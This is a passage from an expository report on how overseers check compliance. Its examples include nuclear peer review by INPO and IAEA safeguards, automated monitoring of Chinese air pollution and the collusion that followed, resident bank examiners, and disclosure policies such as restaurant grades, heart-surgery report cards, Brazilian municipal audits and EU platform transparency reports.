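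Before the visit, the team studies the plant's data and watches staff at busy times, such as a refuelling shutdown. On site it observes maintenance, interviews managers and puts operating crews through simulated emergencies. It compares what it sees with INPO's own standards, which often exceed the legal minimum. At a final meeting, the team gives the utility's chief executive the results, including a rating from 1 to 5. The team may also pass on impressions that it cannot yet prove and that few auditors would put in a report, so that managers can deal with a problem before it affects the plant.

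INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Much of its influence comes from pressure among executives. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing stations have to answer for them. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but was less clear about two of its coal units. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend the utility's membership.

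Poor results also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities set up to insure their plants. Unlike a letter of criticism, a higher premium gives a finance director who doesn't understand reactors a reason to ask what is wrong.

### Whether INPO has made plants safer

American nuclear plants have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they used to, and their safety systems are more reliable. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose reviews he calls "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also mentions 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

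But this evidence is mostly correlational. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained decades of experience. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, since INPO's Jeff Place estimates that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Researchers can try to separate these causes with a model, but that requires assumptions that a randomised trial, such as the one in Gujarat, would not need.

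Other inspections have shown that a review of management can miss faulty equipment. NRC teams used to examine how well plants controlled operations, maintenance and training. *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative office, says NRC staff considered INPO's evaluations similar but more comprehensive. One of the NRC teams inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984. It did not detect the potential for the string of equipment failures and operator errors that later disabled the plant's feedwater system, which supplies cooling water. The NRC then switched to inspections that follow one safety system from design to testing and examine the hardware itself.

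### When governments review each other

Governments use peer review where no higher authority exists. At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, officials from two member states examine a third state's foreign aid with help from the OECD's permanent staff. The OECD publishes the report and later asks what the government has done about it, but it cannot punish a government that does nothing.

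The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, backs its peer reviews with a sanction. Experts from several countries visit the country under review for about two weeks and question officials and banks. They rate its laws against 40 recommendations and separately rate how well its system works in practice in 11 areas. The members discuss the draft report before the FATF publishes it. The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on a public list, and foreign banks then treat customers from that country with more suspicion.

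Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that countries listed by the FATF were more likely than others to criminalize terrorist financing. This evidence is observational. The FATF picks countries with weak laws, and some of them might have changed those laws anyway. A new law is also easier to observe than a fall in money laundering, which nobody can measure directly.

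Countries that have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety review one another mainly on paper. Each government writes a report, the others send questions, and they all meet to discuss the answers. The United States submitted the report containing INPO's chapter as part of this process. It also publishes its replies, as in NRC's *Answers to Questions From the Peer Review By Contracting Parties*, so outsiders can see what other governments asked. Because the reviewers don't visit each plant, they depend on what the government chose to write, much like the reviewers of a scientific paper.

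### What makes peers candid

Nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to criticise one another. A serious accident at one plant can turn the public against every operator. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, hastened the end of nuclear power in Germany. A lenient review may therefore hurt the reviewer's own company. Scientists who review papers have less at stake, because someone else's bad paper rarely harms them.

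The common interest weakens when companies compete or do not expect to share the damage. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place said that INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements with developers who want to protect their designs.

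Confidentiality also helps established members to speak openly. INPO told GAO that if their words might appear in public, plant staff would be less frank, and managers would become defensive and aim to satisfy the rules instead of exceeding them. This is plausible, since INPO relies on people to volunteer faults that an inspector might never find. But INPO is predicting the effects of a policy it has never tried, and the FATF publishes its ratings and still gets countries to take part.

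A shared fear of scandal can also lead peers to keep a serious problem quiet, so peer review needs the backing of a regulator. When INPO finds something that the law requires the utility to report, it tells the utility. If the utility does not report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it. The NRC's resident inspectors also read the evaluation reports. They may not keep copies or base regulatory action on the reports. This protects frankness, but an inspector who notices a danger can still investigate it independently.

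Five people decide whether to renew INPO's accreditation of a training programme, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. This limits how lenient the utilities can be with each other. The NRC also checks the process every year.

A regulator can also rely on the peer reviewers and do less itself. In the early 1980s the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 Nieh defended plans for fewer plant inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC cuts back too far, INPO's members will have less reason to fear that someone else will find problems they overlook.

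### What confidentiality hides from the public

People who live near a nuclear plant bear the risk but cannot read INPO's reports. GAO found that over about two years the NRC had decided not to issue about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned relief valves with wrong settings at three plants. Anyone could read the reports of the individual events, but the public did not learn that the NRC considered the problem relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had issued a similar warning.

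In the 1990s an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer activist Ralph Nader obtained confidential INPO reports for 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the public reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had found, which included rusted parts and unrealistic emergency exercises. INPO also criticises plants for legal practices, so the gap does not prove that the NRC ignored violations. But someone who read only the public reports would have had too favourable a picture of the plants.

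Secrecy also makes it hard to check INPO's claims about its own success. By 2030, INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for events that may precede more serious ones. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that the industry had beaten the annual target every year. INPO's chapter in the NRC report, which the agencies completed in August 2025, describes the goal as "proving to be challenging". Both may be true if the later targets are harder, but outsiders would need the yearly figures to tell.

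INPO could publish those figures, and descriptions of faults that affect many plants, without naming the employees who reported them. It already releases some totals. For example, Place said that just under 70% of the stations INPO oversees, including some abroad, were in the category that needs the least attention. But someone who lives near a plant cannot find out from INPO whether that plant is in this category.

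## Monitoring compliance continuously

INPO's reviewers visit each nuclear plant about every two years. That may be often enough to judge a training programme, which changes slowly, but a plant can open a valve and close it again within the hour. Suppose a violation lasts *L* days, begins at a random moment, and inspectors come every *T* days. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the chance that a visit coincides with the violation is

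L / T

A three-day release has less than a 1% chance of coinciding with a yearly visit and about a 10% chance with a monthly one. An instrument that takes hourly readings would take 72 during the release. Violators can also reduce the chance of detection by stopping when they expect an inspector, as at Tonawanda, or by waiting for a day when the monitor is off, since some American air monitors run only one day in six.

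Continuous measurement can replace a visit when an instrument can measure what the rule limits and the violation is brief or easy to pause. Someone still has to visit to judge whether a repair schedule is sensible.

### From a reading to a response

A reading has no effect until somebody acts on it, and several things have to work before that happens.

| Link | What has to hold | How it can fail |
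|---|---|---|
| Sensor or record | It captures the conduct that the rule limits | At Erie Coke, gas escaped by a route that had no monitor |
| Secure transmission | The overseer receives every reading unaltered | The operator leaves out the worst hours |
| Comparison with a limit | The system compares each reading with the right limit | A yearly average hides a short peak |
| Alert | A breach or a missing reading produces a warning | The system treats a gap in the data as a clean result |
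| Human decision | Someone with authority judges whether the breach is real | Nobody has time to read the alerts |
| Action | The violation stops or the violator pays | In Gujarat, a plant slightly over the limit could expect only a letter |

If each of the six links works 95% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, a violation leads to action in about 74% of cases (0.95⁶). If officials follow up only 20% of the alerts, the figure drops to 15%, and a perfect sensor would raise it only to 16%. An overseer should therefore find the weakest link before buying better instruments. More frequent readings also produce more false alerts. If one reading in 1,000 triggers a false alert, 1,000 factories that each take one reading an hour would produce nearly 9,000 false alerts a year.

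An accurate sensor can still mislead, as when Volkswagen's software reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests.

### What automation revealed about China's air

Chinese cities used to measure their own air pollution and send the results to the central government, which did not check them. City leaders' chances of promotion depended partly on those results, and they could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published its own hourly readings, which were usually higher than the official ones, and public trust in the official figures fell.

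The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to central officials and the public in real time. If readings from neighbouring stations differed, the system raised an alert and central officials could investigate. The first 74 cities had to join by 1 January 2013, another 116 by 1 January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. It covered 654 stations in the 123 cities that had data from both periods. Reported levels of PM10 (dust and soot up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation.

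The air itself had not become dirtier. In a working-paper version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) report that neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings at American consulates jumped at the switch. The cities kept the same PM10 instruments and method, and the weather did not change suddenly. Some cities had joined before their deadline and might have picked a convenient date, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline. The new system required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily average instead of 12, but this could not account for the jump.

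Over the following year, reported pollution stayed roughly 24% to 32% higher than at nearby stations that had not yet switched. Nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6% at the switch, and sulphur dioxide readings did not change significantly. This fits the explanation that officials had been manipulating the figures, because PM10 determined a city's pollution score more than 90% of the time.

The earlier data are therefore unreliable, but to varying degrees. Among 74 cities with enough data to study individually, Greenstone and colleagues found clear underreporting in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more. To correct the earlier data, the researchers trained a neural network on the relationship between satellite haze, weather and PM10 after automation, then used it to estimate the earlier levels. Raising every old reading by a fixed percentage would have overstated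 pollution in cities that had reported accurately. The corrected average was 29% above the reported one, assuming the relationship was the same before automation.

Reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013 while the satellite data showed a downward trend, so anyone relying on the official figures would have concluded that the air was getting worse. Any overseer that improves its monitoring may face the same problem. It can tell better detection from worse conduct if it keeps an independent measurement from before and after the change.

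### How cities regained influence over the readings

Automation protected the data in transit, but the cities' own environmental bureaus still ran the stations, and some officials manipulated what the sensors measured. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes workers spraying water near stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes took it out again when the readings became suspiciously low.

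In 2016 the environment ministry handed almost all of the roughly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose the firms by tender, paid them itself and gave each one cities scattered across the country, so that none would become close to local officials. The arrangement met most of the conditions for an independent auditor but left the firms free to sell other services to the cities they monitored.

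After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to its own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, the pollution reported by the city's stations fell, but satellite measurements did not change. Penalties for air pollution also became less common for firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms farther away, but penalties for noise and water pollution did not.

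Fisman and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities that awarded these contracts. The cities chose when to award them, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. A firm might also have lowered its readings earlier in the hope of winning a contract, which would make the measured effect too small. Still, a general improvement in the air would have shown up in the satellite data.

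The obvious remedy is to bar monitoring firms from other business with the cities they monitor. Fisman and colleagues suspect that the ministry did not do this because a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding. If so, the ministry could have paid more for the monitoring, or routinely compared each station's readings with satellite readings and sent its own staff wherever the two differed.

### Nuclear safeguards as a worked design

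The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to find out whether a country is diverting nuclear material from power stations or laboratories to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept its checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency combines records of nuclear material, instruments and inspections, because a country that can defeat one may not be able to defeat the others.

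The operator of a plant keeps an account of its material, much as a shop keeps an account of its stock. At the end of a period it measures what is there and compares the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and finds 446 kg at the end. It cannot account for 4 kg. If its measurements may be off by 0.5% of the 1,000 kg it received, or 5 kg, the missing 4 kg may be just measurement error. At a plant twice as large, the same percentage error could hide a loss of 10 kg, which is enough for a bomb. Better bookkeeping cannot solve this problem, so the agency also watches the material.

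An inspector who has measured a container's contents can seal it and check the seal on later visits instead of measuring again. Some seals electronically record every opening and can report it remotely. Cameras cover the periods between visits. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the result "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors must examine the container as well as the seal, since someone could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. A broken seal may be the result of an accident rather than theft, so inspectors measure the material again.

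Short-notice inspections make concealment harder. A country could borrow material from another plant to fill a gap during an inspection, or replace fuel with dummies. Both take preparation, so they are easier when the country knows the inspection date in advance.

#### How the goals determine the frequency of visits

The agency defines its detection goals by quantity and time. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into metal bomb components.

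| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into metal components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Highly enriched uranium compounds | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantity determines how thoroughly inspectors must check, and the time determines how often. In the worst case, a country removes material just after an inspection, and nobody notices until the next one. If inspections are *T* days apart, analysing the results takes *a* days and the agency must detect a diversion within *D* days, then

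T + a ≤ D

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that timeliness goals for detection set the frequency of inspections. The goal for spent fuel is 90 days, so if analysis takes two weeks, inspections can be at most 76 days apart. Low-enriched uranium needs far fewer visits, because a country would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

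The goals do not always meet this condition. The agency's traditional goal for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium was about one month, but a country with plutonium metal might finish the components in ten days. The conversion times assume a very well-prepared violator that has already built and tested everything it needs. For such a violator, a monthly visit would come too late, and only a seal or camera that reports immediately could give a timely warning.

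Random visits make it less certain that inspectors will arrive in time. Visits every 90 days guarantee one inspection in any 90-day period and require about four visits a year. If inspectors choose each day by lottery, they need about nine visits a year for a 90% chance of arriving within 90 days of a diversion. It therefore makes sense to keep some regular inspections for timeliness and add random ones that are hard to prepare for.

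The agency has found even its own goals hard to meet. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met its quantity goal at 88% of 276 facilities with material that could go directly into a weapon, and its timeliness goals for such material at 85%.

#### Undeclared sites and lost access

Checking a country's nuclear material accounts can show whether the declared material is there, but not whether the country declared everything. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators learned that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly close to sites the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). In 1997 the agency adopted a model for additional agreements that give it more information and wider access. It now analyses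 every plausible route by which a country could obtain weapons material and plans its checks accordingly.

In Iran, monitoring broke down when inspectors lost access. Before the Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That is more than ten significant quantities. The agency had lacked continuity of knowledge for more than a year, while converting such material could take only weeks.

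The agency cannot rule out that Iran diverted the uranium, but it has not concluded that this happened. If inspectors return, they will have to find the material and measure it again, because no seal or camera record can make up for the gap in monitoring. The agency also cannot force Iran to admit inspectors. Its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, so enforcement depends on governments that disagree about what to do.

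### Overseers who stay on site

Instruments cannot measure some kinds of conduct. A bank can build up dangerous risks through a series of lawful loans, and a company can follow every written rule while its managers punish people who raise problems. Overseers therefore sometimes place people inside the organisation.

American regulators keep teams of examiners working full time on the largest banks, often in the banks' offices. The examiners can read committee papers, question traders and follow a problem for months. They may also hear about a risky plan before the bank carries it out, while it is still easy to change. An auditor who arrives after the end of the year can usually only report what happened.

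A corporate monitor has a narrower task and a fixed term. The monitor, usually a lawyer, checks whether a company is carrying out reforms that it promised in a settlement with prosecutors or that a court ordered. The company pays the monitor and, in settlements with the U.S. Department of Justice, normally proposes the candidates, though prosecutors make the choice. In 2012 HSBC accepted a monitor for five years after admitting that it had failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering money. In 2015 prosecutors told the court that the monitor considered progress too slow and had found managers resisting critical internal audits, which reading the bank's new policies would not have revealed.

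People who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see problems as the staff do. They depend on the company's managers for information and may later want a job there. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found that supervisors were often too deferential to the banks, and one person told him that this "capture" had set in within three weeks. A monitor who hopes for another appointment also has a reason to please the client, as an auditor does.

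As with auditors, rotating staff reduces this risk, but the overseer loses knowledge of the firm. An overseer can keep more of that knowledge by leaving the resident team in place and sending visitors who compare the same activity at several firms. Someone who has just seen how four other banks value a loan will notice if the fifth values it too optimistically. The overseer can also have people outside the resident team decide on penalties. The same precautions would suit embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

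Having examiners on site is of little use if nobody acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had identified many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

### What close monitoring costs the people monitored

Monitoring often collects more than the overseer needs. A camera pointed at a valve also records which workers take long breaks, and a company looking for bribes may read its employees' private messages. The IAEA aims for "minimum intrusion into routine facility operations", partly because its inspectors see commercial and military secrets. In November 2026 Iran complained that an American reward for information about its nuclear work might tempt inspectors to spy, and the agency's head promised to try to protect confidential information.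 A party that believes inspectors pass information to its enemies has a reason to keep them out even when it is following the rules.

Close control may also lead people to do less than they would have done voluntarily. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in an experiment. One participant received 120 units of money and could give some to a partner, who got two units for every one given up. Before the giver decided, the partner could leave the amount open or set a minimum, which was 10 units in one version.

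Many participants gave less when their partner imposed the minimum of 10 units. The average gift was about 23 units without control and 17.5 with it. By contrast, control would have raised a purely selfish giver's gift from nothing to 10 units.

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the 10-unit version and again found hidden costs, but called their study an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, then ran four repetitions with 476 students, using the 10-unit minimum and a lower one. They largely confirmed that control makes some people give less, but the loss was usually too small to seriously undermine the benefit of control.

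The proportion of selfish people could produce such a difference. Suppose that control makes selfish givers raise their gift from 0 to 10 units and generous givers, who resent it, cut theirs from 30 to 20. The average gift then falls by two units if 40% of the group is selfish and rises by two if 60% is.

These experiments tested a compulsory minimum among students playing for small sums, which is quite different from surveillance at work. They also reveal little about a factory that saves money by polluting, because it probably isn't doing anything voluntarily that closer monitoring could discourage. They are more relevant where the overseer depends on effort that no rule can demand, such as a control-room operator reporting a mistake that no instrument recorded. An overseer at such a plant could measure emissions every minute without recording the operators' conversations.

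## Publishing results and acting on them

An overseer who finds a violation can punish it, or publish the finding and leave customers, patients or voters to respond. Publishing costs little and needs no court, so legislatures often choose it over stricter rules. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 disclosure policies, on subjects such as company accounts, food labels and school report cards. It concluded that the policies often fail because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people who should use it.

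### How publication changes conduct

For disclosure to work, users have to receive the information, understand it and act on it, and the organisation has to notice their response and improve. Hygiene grades in restaurant windows can work this way. A diner sees a C at the door, knows it is a poor grade and eats elsewhere. If enough diners do the same, the owner connects the lost business with the grade and cleans the kitchen.

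Hardly any diners will see a restaurant's hygiene grade before choosing where to eat if the county keeps it in an office file. Information that does reach people may be hard to interpret. A neighbour of the Tonawanda coke plant could look up its reported benzene emissions, but a family cannot judge from "6,754 pounds" whether the air is safe, even when the figure is right. Residents who understand the danger may still be unable to move away, because few people will buy a house next to a polluter. A restaurant owner who loses customers because of a poor grade may blame a new competitor, or find a way to improve the grade without cleaning anything.

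Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) compared eight major disclosure policies in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* and argued that the information has to become part of the everyday decisions of both those who use it and those who disclose it. For example, Dai and Luca (2018) reported in *Digitizing Disclosure* that when San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on Yelp, a review site people already use to choose restaurants, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. This result covers only the customers' decisions and does not show that any kitchen became cleaner.

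Companies that have to disclose information care more about disclosure rules than readers do. A new reporting format may cost a company millions while benefiting each reader only a little, so companies have more reason to lobby over what the format leaves out.

### When silence gives bad performers away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, disclosure doesn't need to be compulsory. Suppose restaurants' hygiene scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each owner can post the score or hide it, and diners pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody posts, diners expect 50, so every restaurant above 50 gains by posting. Diners then realise that the restaurants still hiding their scores average 25, so those above 25 gain by posting too. The average then falls to 12.5, and so on, until only the very worst have nothing to gain.

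This argument needs claims that readers can verify. If owners could print their own grades, every window would display an A. Disclosure also has to be cheap. Let *t* be the score at which an owner is indifferent between posting and hiding. The silent restaurants then average *t*/2. If posting costs the equivalent of 10 points,

t − 10 = t / 2, so t = 20

and restaurants below 20 stay silent. Readers also have to notice what is missing. Suppose that half of the diners assume a restaurant without a score is average, at 50. With free posting, *t* = *t*/4 + 25, so restaurants below 33 hide their scores. With the 10-point cost as well, *t* rises to about 47, and nearly half of the restaurants stay silent. Silence is also less revealing if some owners really have no score to post.

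Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants let the county post the grade online after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, as the theory predicts, but among those with an A, the cleanest disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades to show they did not need them. If so, diners could not safely treat a missing grade as a sign of a dirty kitchen. A regulator who wants the public to know about the worst performers will usually have to make disclosure compulsory.

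### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards in their windows. Before that, only about a quarter had hygiene good enough for an A, according to the magazine *Choices*. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so restaurants must have improved too. For years this was the leading example of disclosure that worked.

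Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, disputed the finding that restaurant grade cards reduced illness. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before the cards appeared, and hospital admissions fell sharply across the region when it ended. The researchers applied the original test to southern counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent effect. They also found that a few outbreaks account for most admissions, so a comparison over a few years can easily show an effect where none exists.

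Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the original conclusion in their reply. They acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles admissions was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California, though admissions did fall compared with central and northern California. This pattern could arise if the cards also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, for instance through chains that apply one standard everywhere. But the outbreak explains it without any effect of the cards, and the southern counties are the natural comparison because they shared the outbreak.

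The evidence therefore leaves open whether the cards prevented illness, because according to Ho and colleagues the better-designed tests are too weak to detect even a large effect. The rise in inspection scores is not conclusive evidence of cleaner kitchens, since an inspector may hesitate to give a restaurant 89 points, just short of an A. The Transparency Policy Project (2015), a research group at Harvard, cites work in which Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

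### Heart-surgery report cards

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. They wanted to help patients choose well and to make surgeons improve. But a surgeon's death rate depends partly on how sick the patients are, and Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, pointed out that publishing it gives doctors a reason to turn away the sickest.

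An invented example shows how strong that temptation is. A surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk, so about 2.8% of the patients die. If the surgeon refuses ten of the high-risk patients, the death rate falls to 2%, although nobody has received better care. If those ten patients have a 20% risk of dying without the operation, two of them would die instead of one, and the total number of deaths would rise.

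Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were. But an adjustment can use only what hospitals record, and a surgeon may notice frailty that isn't in the records.

Dranove and his co-authors used national data on elderly patients at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had it, which therefore included deaths among patients who were refused surgery. They found that hospitals did select healthier patients for bypass operations. Severely ill patients had fewer bypasses and more of other, less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover, according to a University of Bristol summary. One benefit, described in NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that a larger share of the sicker surgical patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. Dranove and his co-authors concluded that, on balance, costs rose and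 health worsened, especially for the sickest, "at least in the short run".

The qualification matters because surgeons might improve over several years and states might refine their adjustments. Still, anyone publishing results should ask whether those being measured can choose their cases. A restaurant gets the same inspection whoever eats there, so it cannot raise its score by turning diners away. Schools that select pupils are more like the hospitals, because they can improve their results by choosing whom to admit.

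### Audited mayors in Brazil

Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery in 2003 and auditing how they spent federal money. It published the findings and sent them to the media. Some audits came out before the 2004 municipal elections and others after. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) used this timing to compare mayors with the same amount of reported corruption, who differed mainly in whether voters could read about it before they voted. The study covered 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*.

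In a working version of their paper, Ferraz and Finan (2006) estimated that the audits reduced an incumbent's chance of re-election by about 20%. The effect was larger in places with a radio station, where many voters would hear about a federal audit report that few would look for themselves.

Voting out a corrupt mayor does not ensure that the next one is honest, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan studied later corruption in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2016; published in a journal in 2018). The lottery had picked some municipalities more than once (IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities), so the researchers could compare places that had been audited before with places being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action against the municipality's politicians 20% more likely.

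They then used a model to estimate that most of the reduction in corruption came from politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election, chiefly prosecution. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8% figure comes from the lottery. But it is plausible, because Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row and voters have little power over a mayor who cannot stand again. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of environmental cases, similarly concludes that disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour, and that those working through the law show the most promise. Publication seems to work best when it also raises the expected penalty, which determines whether inspections deter.

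### Europe's rules for online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act combines most of these methods. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must publish reports on how they moderate content, submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database, assess the risks their services create, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them for breaking these rules.

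Outsiders can compare the reports with the database because both should describe the same decisions. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and De Bruijn, 2025) did this for Instagram. Instagram's third report gave 18.0 million account terminations, but the database had 12.6 million for the same period. For the next period, the report gave 18.5 million and the database had 23.7 million. Instagram's reported content removals also fell from 76 million to under 7 million over four reports. The reports didn't explain the fall, so readers could not tell whether users were behaving better, Instagram was enforcing less or the counting method had changed.

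In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first set of these reports, covering the second half of 2025, against 630 million database records from eight platforms. The table gives the paper's counts, in millions, of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions.

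| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported figures within about 10% of those in the database, but YouTube reported nearly 180 times as many actions on ordinary content as it had entered there. For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat entered 1.76 million in the database but reported only 2,961. X labelled almost all its database entries as synthetic media and said it had handled practically all of them without automation on the day users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

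Even a correctly completed template can mislead. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content was 98.9% accurate. Accuracy counts every correct decision, including decisions to leave harmless videos alone. If 1% of videos break the rules, a program that flags nothing is 99% accurate and catches no violations. Recall, or the detection rate, is more informative here, and YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. The gap is so large that YouTube may have calculated the two figures differently, which a reader who saw only the accuracy figure would have no reason to suspect.

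These comparisons reveal contradictions but not their causes. A platform may have made a mistake, counted actions on accounts differently from actions on posts, or interpreted the rules in two ways. Trujillo and colleagues also point out that they cannot tell which source is more accurate, or find decisions that a platform left out of both. They recommend clearer definitions and an automatic check of every report before publication. Such a check could reject country codes where the template requires languages, an error in some of the 2025 reports, and flag totals that differ greatly from the database. Somebody with access to the platform's own records would still have to find out why the totals differ.

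#### What the auditors concluded

The auditors have that access. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first 19 audits to test whether audits make platform reports reliable. She found that they revealed significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their reporting duties. But she notes that platform auditors began with almost no standards, whereas financial auditors have standards developed over decades. *DSA Audits*, from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, describes one result, in which auditors found eight platforms compliant with the rule on labelling influencers' advertisements, although the auditors had interpreted the rule differently and tested it with varying rigour.

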